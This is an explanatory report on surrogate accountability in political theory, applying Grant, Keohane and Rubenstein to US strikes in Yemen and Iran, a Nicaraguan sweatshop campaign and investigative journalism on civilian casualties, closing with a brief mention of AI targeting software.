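# Surrogate accountability: third parties who hold a powerful state to account for the outsiders it affects

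## Why people harmed by a foreign power need someone else to hold it to account

In surrogate accountability, a third party holds a powerful actor to account on behalf of people who cannot do it themselves. The third party may be a human rights group, a newspaper, a court or another government. The idea comes from political theory, and one of its main uses is to analyze states that harm people outside their borders.

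On 17 April 2025, for example, US forces bombed the port of Ras Isa in Yemen during a campaign against the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of the country's north. The attack killed 80 civilians. Most of the workers who died were their families' main breadwinners, and the families have since fallen deeper into poverty and hunger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026). Eleven days later, another US attack killed 68 people at a site where Houthi authorities held African migrants. The Pentagon accepts both figures but decided that condolence payments to survivors and bereaved families were not "appropriate".

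Take a family that lost its earner at the port. Here is what it cannot do:

- vote against the president who ordered the campaign, or against the members of Congress who funded it
- dismiss or discipline the officers who chose the target
- withhold money or supplies that the US military needs
- make the Pentagon answer its questions. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* goes to Congress, because an American statute requires it. The military reviewers visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses, as Thairath Online reported; they worked from intelligence, surveillance images and public sources.
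- take its case to some world authority that compensates people for wrongs by states, since none exists.

It is less clear whether the family could sue. Foreigners do bring claims in American courts. In November 2026, for example, a group of fishermen from Ecuador filed one over a drone attack (Reuters, *Ecuadorean Fishermen Sue Trump Administration Over Pacific Drone Attack*, 2026). But winning a suit is much harder than filing one, and a family that has just lost its income would struggle to pay for lawyers and evidence.

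This is, if anything, a favourable case, because the families from the port at least have an official admission. The United States is one of very few countries whose military publishes figures on the civilians it kills, and the two Yemen tolls are among the largest it has ever accepted, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Others have no such admission. Costs of War's *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026) reports that the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights counted 208 civilian deaths in the same campaign, while the Pentagon counts 153.

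### What accountability requires

Research in this field usually starts from the definition of accountability that the political scientists Grant and Keohane proposed in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). An *accountability holder* has the right to measure the conduct of another party, the *power-wielder*, against a standard, to judge whether the power-wielder has met its responsibilities, and to impose sanctions if it has not. Sanctions can range from a damaged reputation to a prison sentence. The accountability holder needs information to do this, and acts after the conduct has taken place. Grant and Keohane also require that people generally recognise both the standard and the accountability holder's right to apply it.

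The Yemen case has some of these elements. There is a recognised standard, and the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch both appeal to it, though they disagree about the verdict. When the Pentagon submitted its figures, it claimed "a strong record of compliance with the law of war". Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) contrasts that claim with the deaths. Some information is also available, but the families have no sanction and no recognised right to impose one. Even a condolence payment would not have given them either, because the payer decides whether to make it.

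Grant and Keohane distinguish two answers to the question of who should have that right. On the *delegation* model, power-wielders answer to those who entrusted them with power. On the *participation* model, they answer to those whom their actions affect. Inside a democracy the two models give nearly the same answer, since the people who live under the government also elect it, but the answers differ when a state acts across a border. US commanders answer to the president, to Congress and ultimately to American voters, so the Yemen campaign had plenty of accountability holders by the delegation model, but by the participation model it lacked the most obvious ones, the people in Yemen whom it affected. Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, calls these internal and external accountability, and argues that people who call institutions "unaccountable" often mean that they answer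 to the wrong people.

But the participation model needs a limit. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. This report therefore uses *affected outsiders* more narrowly, to mean people who are seriously affected by a state's conduct but are not its citizens and have no vote or office in it. Who qualifies depends largely on the word "seriously", which leaves some cases unclear. A farmer who loses some income to another country's trade policy is one such case, while the port workers' families qualify on any reading.

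### Coercion and checks are something else

Grant and Keohane do not count a war or a threat as "holding someone accountable", though politicians often describe them that way. In the classical European balance of power, states restrained one another by threatening force, and a state that backed down had yielded without being judged under rules that bound it. They treat the tariff negotiations of the nineteenth century the same way. Governments limited what their rivals could get, but they had joined no common institution and taken on no prior obligations, so they had nothing to answer for.

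Their most instructive example is Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader against whom there was substantial evidence of large-scale ethnic cleansing. In a draft of the same article, Grant and Keohane (2004) distinguish between coercion and accountability in the events of his fall. They classify NATO's 1999 war, which forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo, as punishment through coercion, whatever its motives, along with the heavy American pressure on Serbia to hand him over. They classify his election defeat and his trial in The Hague as accountability.

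Holding Milošević to account depended on coercion at two points. Defeat in the war made him unpopular before he lost the election, and he reached the courtroom after a powerful state had put pressure on a weaker one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a foreign government will act for the victims of another state, because a government that imposes a penalty may be enforcing a standard or pursuing its own quarrel, and the penalty can look the same in both cases. Under Grant and Keohane's definition, the difference depends on whether the target had an obligation under an accepted standard and whether others recognise the government's right to judge.

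If recognition had to include the target's consent, any state could escape accountability by denying that anyone may judge it. Grant and Keohane seem to require less. They accept that activists held the sportswear firm Nike to account in the 1990s over conditions in its contractors' factories, although Nike had not necessarily broken any law and had received no power from the activists. So a standard can be sufficient if enough people share it, but Grant and Keohane do not specify how many people, or which ones.

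*Checks and balances* also differ from accountability, mainly in timing. A check prevents an abuse by requiring several institutions to agree before anyone can act. The American president's veto is a check because it can stop a bill from becoming law, whereas impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it punishes an official for something already done. The two overlap somewhat, since the fear of later punishment can also deter abuse.

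Affected outsiders have no say in the veto or impeachment, and they have little influence over a state's other precautions. The US Army had an office for reducing civilian harm in combat. Its purpose was largely preventive, though it was not strictly a check because it belonged to the same military that does the bombing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that its staff fell from roughly 200 to 11 in March 2025, the month the campaign against the Houthis began. When a state cuts back its precautions, outsiders depend more on what someone can do after the harm occurs.

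### Why a democracy's voters are not enough

Elections make a government responsive to its citizens, and for that reason they can work against everyone else. If a policy benefits citizens but harms foreigners, a government that serves its voters faithfully has every reason to adopt it. Grant and Keohane therefore doubt that elections make a democratic state a safer neighbour.

Farm subsidies illustrate this claim well, though Grant and Keohane discuss them for a different purpose. When they wrote, rich countries were spending about seven times as much on agricultural subsidies as on official development aid, and the subsidies severely harmed very poor countries. The farmers who received the money could vote for the governments that paid it, but the foreign farmers who had to compete with them could not. Grant and Keohane warn that relying on domestic elections could widen the gap between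 rich and poor countries, because rich countries are generally more democratic.

Air strikes raise a similar problem. The Houthis had been attacking commercial ships in the Red Sea, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said it struck the port in Hodeida province to deprive them of fuel and revenue, according to Finley (2026), in *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*. Whether or not American voters gain much from safer shipping, people in Hodeida cannot vote against US politicians over the strike.

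Still, people biased against outsiders can have some concern for them. Congress made the annual casualty report compulsory after pressure from civil society groups, including Airwars. US Senator Reed publicised the figures for 2025 when they came out. In *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, his office said the Yemen strikes had been the deadliest incidents of civilian harm by US forces in decades until a strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. Keohane argues that criticism from abroad fosters such concern by giving a government's domestic opponents arguments and moral support, and by worrying other citizens who care about the country's standing. He writes that the American public's reaction to the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo was muted, but the stronger reaction elsewhere kept attention on the abuse and made it resonate more at home.

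If Keohane is right, a democracy's voters can sometimes act on an outsider's grievance. But someone has to tell them about it first, and they may still ignore it.

### What restrains a very powerful state

Besides elections, Grant and Keohane identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, most of which weaken as a state gets stronger. A superior can discipline a subordinate, but no state has a superior. Lenders and donors can supervise a poor country that relies on their money, which a large, rich state does not need. Investors can charge a reckless government more for its debt, though Grant and Keohane think that large and powerful states do not depend on markets either. Courts can punish, but no strong international legal structure governs what such states do, and they often resist the courts that exist. The main exception is the World Trade Organization, whose rulings bind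 even powerful members. The two remaining mechanisms, which do reach very powerful states across a range of issues, are *peer accountability*, in which other governments judge a state and cooperate with it less, and *public reputation*.

In 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying legitimacy to its attack on Iraq, but the United States attacked anyway. Grant and Keohane give three reasons why such pressure can fail. There was no firm consensus on what counted as legitimate conduct. A state with great resources, including military force, needs its critics' goodwill less. And if its own public does not mind foreign criticism, its leaders face no consequences at home. Keohane concludes that extremely powerful states "seem virtually immune from accountability if they refuse to accept it".

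He thinks reputation has some value. After the invasion, he notes, the American government worked to repair its image by accepting a central role for the United Nations in relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami and agreeing that the International Criminal Court might have jurisdiction over crimes in Sudan. These were real concessions, but they required fairly little sacrifice, and none of them made an American official answer for anything done in Iraq.

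The evidence is two decades old and comes mainly from one country over a few years. The claim about markets seems weakest, because even a very rich state buys things it cannot easily make, and a seller can refuse. The general pattern has held up better. In the Yemen case, the United States faced criticism from human rights groups, published its own count of the dead, and decided for itself to pay nothing.

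Grant and Keohane write that "those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves." In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, Keohane (2003) gives the example of Stalin, who was officially an agent of the Soviet legislature. A member who demanded an explanation from him would not have lived long. Keohane argues that a formal right to an answer achieves nothing without some ability to punish. He adds that sanctions often hurt those who impose them too, so even someone who has the power to punish may prefer not to use it.

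### The surrogate, and a limit case

A *surrogate* is a third party that sets standards, gathers information or imposes sanctions for accountability holders who cannot do so themselves. In *Accountability in an unequal world*, Jennifer Rubenstein presents surrogate accountability as a second-best option for a world in which the inequality between the parties is unlikely to disappear soon.

A surrogate does not have to do all three jobs. The Pentagon accepted three incidents in Yemen, all of which had been referred to the US military by Airwars, an organisation outside government that documents civilian casualties. In February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 more that non-governmental organisations had reported. Airwars could supply information but could do little about the refusal to pay.

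A harder case than the present-day United States is the hypothetical limit case of an *AI-superior* state, one whose lead in artificial intelligence gives it a large and lasting military, economic and intelligence advantage over all other states. Grant and Keohane were not writing about AI, but in their account a state becomes harder to hold to account as it needs others less, and an AI-superior state might need them less than any state so far. A surrogate that could still penalize such a state could probably penalize a weaker one too.

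How much surrogates help affected outsiders depends partly on whose interests they serve. The participation model assumes that nobody else knows your interests as well as you do, or cares about them as much. A surrogate is by definition somebody else, so its standards, inquiries and sanctions may reflect what its donors, voters or shareholders want rather than what the affected people would have chosen. Their usefulness also depends on which surrogates have leverage, meaning the ability to impose a penalty that the state cannot easily avoid, and which would keep it if one state became far more powerful than the rest.

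## How a surrogate stands in for the affected

Rubenstein's *Accountability in an unequal world* starts with *standard accountability*, her term for the case in which accountability holders judge the power-wielder themselves. It examines what goes wrong when they are much weaker than the power-wielder. Dania's *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* (2021) reproduces her diagram, which has three stages: standard, information and sanction. The accountability holders endorse a standard that the power-wielder also recognises, learn whether it has complied, and then sanction it, help sanction it or decide not to.

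Voters go through these stages with a politician. They favour certain policies, follow what she does in office, and then re-elect her or vote her out. Customers do much the same when they boycott a company that exploits its workers. In Rubenstein's model, a failure deserves a sanction only if the power-wielder has no justification or excuse, so whoever controls the sanction also decides whether a justification or excuse is good enough.

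The power-wielder needs to know the standard and the likely penalty beforehand. Dania adds that the penalty has to be the right size, because the power-wielder will accept one that is too mild and break the rule anyway, but may stop taking even worthwhile risks if it is too severe.

### Why inequality breaks the sanction first

Dania calls sanctions the weakest link in the chain of accountability. She gives the example of a worker in a multinational's factory who does not complain because she is desperately poor and easy to replace. The worker may know the standard, and know better than anyone that the factory breaks it, but she has no way to penalize the owner. Illness, illiteracy and exclusion from politics can leave people in the same position.

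Losing the sanction also reduces the information that affected people get. A power-wielder usually has the best information about its own conduct and wants to hide whatever might get it punished. It still has a moral reason to disclose, since the people it affects deserve to know. If they can punish it, it also has a strategic reason, since it wants to persuade them that it has complied. Rubenstein argues that this strategic incentive grows with their role in the sanction. People who cannot punish anyone therefore have to rely on the power-wielder's conscience. Shareholders who can dismiss a board, by contrast, get an annual report. The Pentagon's casualty report fits the pattern, because it goes to Congress, which controls the military's budget, and not to the families in Yemen.

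But the strategic reason gives a power-wielder a motive to persuade, and it can do that with false information as well as true. So even accountability holders who can impose a strong sanction need some way to check what they are told.

Inequality also affects the standards. When two sides negotiate a rule, the weaker side tends to get a lax or vague one, and it is at a disadvantage again when they later argue about what the rule means. Affected outsiders often have no part in the negotiation.

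If Rubenstein is right about the incentives, publishing more information will not by itself help people who cannot act on it. Giving them a way to sanction the power-wielder, or finding someone who will do so for them, could also improve the information, because the power-wielder would then need to convince someone.

### Replacing one stage at a time

Rubenstein describes three versions of the surrogate model. In each, a third party takes over one stage of accountability and the accountability holders keep the other two. An NGO might negotiate a labour standard with a factory owner and leave the workers to enforce it. Journalists might find out how a company behaves so that people who already have the power to sanction it can do so. Or donors might cut off an aid organisation that falls below accepted standards, which the people who receive the aid cannot do.

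Surrogates can also divide several stages among themselves, but there is no guarantee that anyone will take over the missing stage. In the Yemen case, the missing stage was the sanction.

Whether someone is a surrogate depends partly on whether the affected people can sanction them. In Rubenstein's examples, aid recipients cannot punish the donors who act for them, and Chinese peasants could not punish the NGOs that penalised the World Bank for failing to protect or compensate the peasants. Koenig-Archibugi (2010), in *Accountability in transnational relations*, describes this inability to sanction as a crucial feature and concludes that surrogates are not links in a chain of accountability. By this criterion, a union leader whom workers elect is not a surrogate, and neither is a lawyer whom they can dismiss, but a foreign campaigner who takes up their complaint is a surrogate because they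 cannot remove her. She may still serve the workers better than a corrupt union leader would.

### What second-best means

Rubenstein uses "second-best" to mean that surrogate accountability should provide as many of the benefits of standard accountability as the inequality allows. In her view, it provides only some of those benefits, has a few of its own, and is still usually worse than standard accountability.

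Deterrence is the benefit of standard accountability that a surrogate can most easily preserve. A state that expects to lose money over an abuse has the same reason to avoid it whether the victims or a foreign government will impose the loss. The victims may also get a public record of what happened, or compensation. Surrogate accountability plausibly also has a benefit that standard accountability lacks, because a surrogate can act for people who are dead, in hiding or too scattered to organise.

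The affected people do not control what a surrogate does. If a foreign government penalised the United States over the port strike, that government would decide how large the penalty should be, whether to accept the American excuse and when to settle. A family that disagreed could do nothing about it. The family would also be just as weak the next time, which is why Dania treats surrogates as a short-term remedy. She thinks surrogates should help the people they act for become able to hold power-wielders to account themselves.

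Rubenstein's test for a surrogate is how closely it matches what the accountability holders would have done at each stage: setting standards, making inquiries and imposing sanctions. This closeness is called *fidelity* here. Dania contrasts this test with the way people judge an elected politician, who is entitled to office because she won the vote, however badly she then performs. A surrogate has no such entitlement, so its claim to act depends entirely on its performance.

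The test is hard to apply because it compares what the surrogate did with a choice the affected never got to make. People who have never had a chance of compensation may ask for very little, and it is unclear whether a surrogate should go by what they ask for now or by what they would demand if they had more power. The affected may also disagree. If one bereaved family wants money and another wants a trial, no single sanction is closest to what "the affected" would have chosen.

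### Can anyone verify a claim to act for others?

Koenig-Archibugi accepts that the distinction between standard and surrogate accountability matters in theory and in ethics, but he doubts that researchers can make much use of it. It is hard to establish whether an actor is acting for a weaker one or just promoting its own interests and values. Claims to act for others are also very common in politics, and someone has to judge whether to believe them. For example, a government that invades its neighbour can say that it is protecting a minority there.

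Koenig-Archibugi may overstate how often NGOs claim to act for others. In *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), Rubenstein cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of the NGOs examined claimed to be "speaking for" the global South or its NGOs. Many prefer to call themselves partners. Rubenstein thinks they sometimes do represent people while denying it. The practical problem therefore differs slightly from the one Koenig-Archibugi describes, because an observer who looked only for organisations that claim to act for others would miss many that do.

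His objection is also mostly about motives, whereas Rubenstein's test is how well the surrogate's actions match what the affected people want. A newspaper that exposes an atrocity to sell copies may still find out exactly what the survivors wanted the world to know, and a sincere campaigner may badly misjudge what they wanted.

Rubenstein describes a possible case of the latter. In 2010 the United States passed a law that required companies to show that the minerals in their products either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two advocacy groups, Enough and Global Witness, led the campaign for the law and helped to write it. Academics and activists in both countries warned beforehand that mining companies would leave rather than pay to comply, and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs. Rubenstein judges that this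 seems largely to have happened, though Enough disputes it. We can ask whether Congolese miners wanted the law without knowing the two groups' real motives.

Researchers can sometimes find out what the affected people want. In *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance*, Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) studied private schemes that promote labour rights. In most of these schemes, consumers and activists hold the managers to account "on behalf" of workers. They report that some of the schemes adopt policies their supposed beneficiaries do not seem to welcome. This finding counts against surrogates, but it also counts against the strongest version of the 2010 objection, because it is a judgement about how faithfully surrogates represent the affected, and Koenig-Archibugi helped to make it.

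Some surrogates make it easier to check whether they are acting for the affected. The Clean Clothes Campaign, which supports garment workers, has a procedure that starts when workers, together with local unions and NGOs, ask for help and supply information about alleged violations. Such a request is decent evidence that the campaign is acting for the workers. But Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2016), in *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?*, find that in many other schemes the ways for workers to take part are weak, indirect or missing. Kate Macdonald's *Accountability in Global Economic Governance* (2018) identifies the main risk as surrogates that have no explicit authorisation and whose values or interests differ from those of the people they claim to represent.

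So the objection is a good reason not to reserve "surrogate" for third parties with pure motives. It is weaker if the word describes only what a third party does, and the party's fidelity to the affected is judged separately in each case. This definition does count some rather unattractive actors as surrogates, such as a government that penalises a rival's abuses mainly because of the rivalry.

### The Nicaraguan garment campaign

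The garment industry provides a good example. In 1997 campaigners gathered evidence about conditions in Nicaraguan factories that sewed clothes for the United States, and the American television programme *Hard Copy* broadcast it. Terry Macdonald and Kate Macdonald discussed the case in a 2006 article on the industry, and Dania retells it. The power-wielders were mainly companies rather than a state, but the stages are unusually easy to tell apart.

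The workers' own government could do little for them. Nicaraguan law protected workers extensively, according to Macdonald in *Public accountability within transnational supply chains*, but the labour ministry had inspected the 62 factories in the free-trade zones only 75 times in four years, and the largest fine it could impose was about $630. Investors could easily move their factories elsewhere, and they openly preferred countries where labour law would not cause them "problems". In 1999 the women's organisation María Elena Cuadra initiated a bill to make the companies' tax exemptions depend on obeying the labour laws, but the National Assembly did not pass it. The workers' own power to sanction the companies was also fragile. Zwerdling (2000) reported that at least four companies had suddenly fired union leaders and members since late 1999.

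Outsiders set some of the standards, with coalitions of campaigners promoting "core labor standards" for workers across the global South. The Nicaraguan workers also had a standard of their own. The labour minister signed a ten-point code of ethics for the zone, which Sandra Ramos, the coordinator of María Elena Cuadra, called the result of five years of hard work, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation's *Nicaragua Minister Signs Code of Ethics for Women Workers*. The Ökumenisches Büro's *Das zentralamerikanische Frauennetzwerk* reports that the code had the force of law, that the managers of 20 companies also signed it, and that Ramos's organisation was to help monitor it.

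A document like this is very useful for judging fidelity, because anyone can compare what foreign campaigners demanded with what a local organisation had asked for. It is imperfect evidence of what the workers wanted. The Ökumenisches Büro, a German solidarity group, also reports that cooperation between the women's network and the Nicaraguan unions was going very badly, so more than one organisation claimed to know the workers' interests.

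**Information.** The workers in Nicaragua already knew how the factories treated them. One told Zwerdling that her supervisor sent her to fetch colleagues who had spent too long in the toilet, even when they were ill. American shoppers did not know about these conditions. As surrogates, the campaigners and broadcasters mainly passed this information from the workers, who could not use it, to the shoppers, who could. This differs a little from Rubenstein's diagram, in which the accountability holders lack information and a surrogate obtains it.

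**Sanction.** On 4 December 1997 the Campaign for Labor Rights, an American activist group, sent its supporters an alert titled *"Hard Copy" Exposes Nicaraguan Sweatshops*, which asked them to write to the retailers Wal-Mart, Kmart and J.C. Penney. A letter costs a retailer almost nothing, but it carries the threat that the writer will shop elsewhere. Macdonald explains that the pressure belonged at this end of the supply chain because a company can move its factories to another country but not its customers, and nearly all the clothes from the zone went to the United States.

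By the same reasoning, she argues, the American government had more power over conditions in these factories than any other state. It had trade rules that linked imports to labour standards, but it usually put its wider foreign policy or the protection of its own industries ahead of foreign workers. The workers therefore had little reason to rely on the potential surrogate with the strongest sanction.

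It is hard to show that the campaign changed much. Dania writes that the exposé led Nike and Reebok, among others, to admit responsibility, but this seems doubtful because the alert that followed the broadcasts targeted three other companies. Despite the letters, those three were still buying jeans from Chentex, one of the zone's factories, when The Nation published *Countdown in Managua*. That article reports that Nicaragua's clothing exports, most of them bound for the United States, grew from $73 million in 1995 to $232 million in 1998.

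That alone does not make the campaign a failure. A worker who needs her wages may want the retailer to press the factory and keep buying from it. If campaigners had ended the orders, they might have harmed her as the minerals law apparently harmed Congolese miners. The dismissals of union members are better evidence that conditions had not improved much. The publicity may have helped María Elena Cuadra get its code, although Ramos credited the workers' own long struggle.

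### When a state complies and when a surrogate acts

The two conditions below are this report's simplification, not Rubenstein's, and the numbers in the examples are invented. The conditions assume that states and surrogates add up gains and losses on a single scale, which real ones do only roughly.

A state complies with a standard when

q × s > g

Here q is the chance that someone finds out about an abuse and sanctions the state for it, s is the state's loss from the sanction, and g is its gain from the abuse. Suppose q = 0.3, s = 400 and g = 100. The expected loss from the abuse is 0.3 × 400 = 120, which exceeds the gain of 100, so the state complies. It would stop complying if q fell to 0.25, or if s fell to about 333.

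Because q and s multiply, even a good investigation achieves almost nothing if the sanction is close to zero. The Nicaraguan inspections came close to this. Inspectors made 75 visits to 62 factories over four years, or about 0.3 visits per factory per year. Even if every visit had ended in the maximum fine of $630, a factory would have expected to pay only about $190 a year. Any factory that saved more than that by breaking the law was better off breaking it, unless it feared consequences other than the fine.

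The condition depends on a standard, even though it has no term for one, because a sanction deters a state only if the state can avoid it by behaving well. Suppose a hostile government would find a pretext to impose the same sanction with a chance of 0.1 even if the state complied. Compliance would then lower the chance of a sanction only from 0.3 to 0.1. This reduces the expected sanction by 0.2 × 400 = 80, which is less than the 100 the state gains from the abuse, so it commits the abuse. A government that uses human rights as cover for its own quarrel may therefore fail to protect anyone, even if its sanctions are severe.

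A surrogate acts when

w × h + b > c + r

The letters stand for the following:

- w is the weight that the surrogate gives to outsiders, where 1 would mean that it minds harm to them as much as an equal cost to itself
- h is the harm to them that it expects to prevent
- b is its own benefit from acting, such as donations, readers or an advantage over a rival
- c is the cost of the work or of the sanction
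- r is the retaliation it expects. Nicaragua, for instance, deported the American campaigner Charles Kernaghan after his group had spent four days interviewing factory workers, as Democracy Now!'s *National Labor Committee Exposes Kohl's Department Store Use of Sweatshop Labor* reported.

If w = 0.1, h = 300, b = 20, c = 15 and r = 20, the left side is 0.1 × 300 + 20 = 50 and the right side is 15 + 20 = 35, so the surrogate acts. Neither of its reasons is enough alone, because the left side would be 30 without the surrogate's own benefit and 20 without its concern for outsiders. The surrogate would also stay out if the retaliation it expected rose from 20 to 35.

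This helps show what is right in Koenig-Archibugi's objection. A surrogate that cares nothing for outsiders but gains 50 for itself has the same total as the one in the example, so knowing only that both acted is not enough to tell them apart. A longer record can reveal the difference. If the harm doubles to 600, the total for the surrogate that cares a little rises to 80, while the other stays at 50. If the cost and retaliation then come to 60, only the one that cares will carry on. So it is worth checking whether, over the years, an organisation has followed the gravest abuses or those easiest to raise money for.

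A surrogate can care about the affected and still not represent them faithfully, because h is the harm it *expects* to prevent, and that expectation can be wrong. Enough and Global Witness may have cared a great deal about Congolese miners and still misjudged how the law would affect them.

The two conditions also affect each other. If the state's gain rises from 100 to 150, an expected cost of 120 no longer deters it. A surrogate that foresees this expects to prevent no harm, so h drops to zero, and the surrogate's remaining benefit of 20 does not cover its costs of 35. It gives up, which lowers q and makes the next abuse less risky for the state.

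Something similar can happen when no surrogate is strong enough alone. Suppose two organisations could each add 0.15 to q. One alone produces an expected penalty of 0.15 × 400 = 60, which is too little to deter a gain of 100. Together they produce 120, which is enough. If each will act only when it expects to prevent harm, neither will act unless it expects the other to. A newspaper may decide against an expensive investigation because it doubts that any court will take up the case, and the court may never get a case because nobody has investigated.

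## Finding out what was done: journalists and independent investigators

Outside investigators can often establish what a state did, even when the state denies it, though they cannot fine it or jail its officers. To do this, they have to turn a rumour into a finding that the state's own experts cannot easily refute. They usually follow the steps below, moving back and forth between them.

| Step | What the investigator needs | Who controls it |
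|---|---|---|
| Report of harm | Someone who notices, and a working phone or internet connection | Residents, local media and the government that runs the network |
| Witness accounts | Survivors who feel safe enough to talk | The survivors, and the authorities they live under |
| Footage | The earliest copy, and ideally the person who filmed it | Whoever filmed it, then the platforms that host it |
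| Satellite images | Pictures of the site from before and after | Governments and a few companies, which governments can press to withhold them |
| Internal records | A leak, or a legal right to request documents | Mainly the state under investigation |
| Place and time | Landmarks, shadows and other footage to compare | Mostly nobody, because the material is public |
| Attribution | Knowledge of who has the weapon and who was operating there | Arms experts and the armed forces |
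| Right of reply | An answer from the accused | The accused |
| Publication | Money, lawyers and an audience | Editors and owners, who also decide which victims get coverage |

The most technical step is establishing where and when a video was filmed. To find the place, an investigator matches a wall, a minaret or the line of a hill with a satellite image. Shadows help establish the time. If a 3-metre pole casts a 3-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, because the tangent of that angle is 3/3 = 1. At a known place and date, the sun reaches that height at most twice, once before noon and once after, and the investigator can tell which from the direction of the shadow.

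Attribution causes the most disputes. People who are bombed rarely know whose aircraft did it, so investigators try to rule out everyone who could not have carried out the attack. They also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, such as when ten news sites embed the same video.

The right of reply is partly a matter of fairness, because the accused state may have a justification or excuse that nobody else knows about. Its answer is also useful evidence, since a specific denial gives the investigator something to check.

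A state under investigation has little control over most of these steps. Journalists and independent investigators can often work out what happened and who did it without the state's help. Finding out why it happened is harder, because the answer is usually in internal records, which take a leak or a lawsuit to get.

### The Civilian Casualty Files

The journalist Azmat Khan used internal US military records and visits to bombed sites for *The Civilian Casualty Files*, an investigation The New York Times published in December 2021. She began asking for the records in 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents, and the Times had to sue to get them. The newspaper obtained more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of reported civilian deaths in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible.

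The files showed that military reviewers had visited the site of a strike in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two. Khan and her colleagues went to more than 100 sites.

One was the Syrian village of Tokhar, which American special operations forces bombed in July 2016. They reported that they had killed 85 fighters, and the military later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians had died among them. Khan found that the bombs had killed more than 120 villagers, who were sheltering in houses far from the front line.

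The military's files attributed only 4% of the cases to misidentification, or mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. This kind of mistake is hard to catch from the air, because an analyst who took a family for fighters before the strike will probably read the video the same way afterwards. The sites were not a random sample of all strikes, so the investigation could not produce a reliable total for the whole war.

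In January 2022 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Pentagon published it that August. Khan's work was probably one of several causes. A US missile had killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, and reporters at the Times and elsewhere had also quickly discredited the official account of that strike. Congress directed the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

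The victims gained much less. The records the Times obtained contained no finding of wrongdoing, and the military had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. The Pentagon could also undo the reform. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Center, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had stopped its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

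### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south-east. Teachers at the school, which taught both boys and girls, had just begun calling parents to collect their children.

Investigators had very little access. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and families in Minab feared retribution if they spoke, as the Associated Press reports. The Iranian government also had an obvious interest in the story. It organised a mass funeral that victims' parents had to attend, and state media called the children martyrs.

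So most of the early evidence was material that people could examine from abroad. A video that appeared on 8 March seemed to show a Tomahawk cruise missile striking a building near the school, according to eight munitions experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Trevor Ball of the research collective Bellingcat was the first to verify it. An expert told CBS News that Iran, Israel and the Gulf states do not have Tomahawks. The video alone does not establish who struck the school, because the missile in it hits a different building.

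Other evidence narrowed the gap:

- Satellite images showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school, as reported in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A single stray missile would not leave that pattern.
- The Pentagon had itself published video of warships firing Tomahawks at Iran that day.
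- Iran's state broadcaster showed fragments that experts found consistent with a Tomahawk. TIME (2026) could not verify where anyone had collected them, so they are weaker evidence.
- The United States and Israel had divided the country between them, and American forces were striking the south.

Leaks then supported what outside investigators had found. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, and The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that preliminary findings also pointed to US forces. The White House press secretary replied that the investigation was still going on. President Trump had suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official offered evidence for this.

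The leaks also gave a reason for the strike on the school. According to The Jordan Times' *What we know about the strike on an Iran school*, the building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and officers had set the target coordinates with outdated data. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. The school had a public website throughout that time. The official said the analyst's finding had not reached the people who developed targets.

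How culpable this makes the United States is still disputed. Sarah Yager argued in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* that the US military had broken the laws of war and could not excuse the strike as an innocent error. In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had aimed at the school building, had known of a substantial risk that it was civilian, and had acted recklessly. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had testified in May that the inquiry was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base.

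The number of dead is fairly well established. Iranian officials have given totals of more than 175, and state media settled on 168. Airwars, an independent group that had no access to the site, spent months working through public material and named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Its estimate is below the highest Iranian figures, which is some reason to trust it, and other people can check the names because Airwars publishes them.

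### What is known of AI's role in the strike

The evidence about AI is much thinner. The campaign used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff find and process targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. Maven includes Anthropic's language model Claude, according to Newswav's *Bombing of girls’ school in Iran that killed more than 150*.

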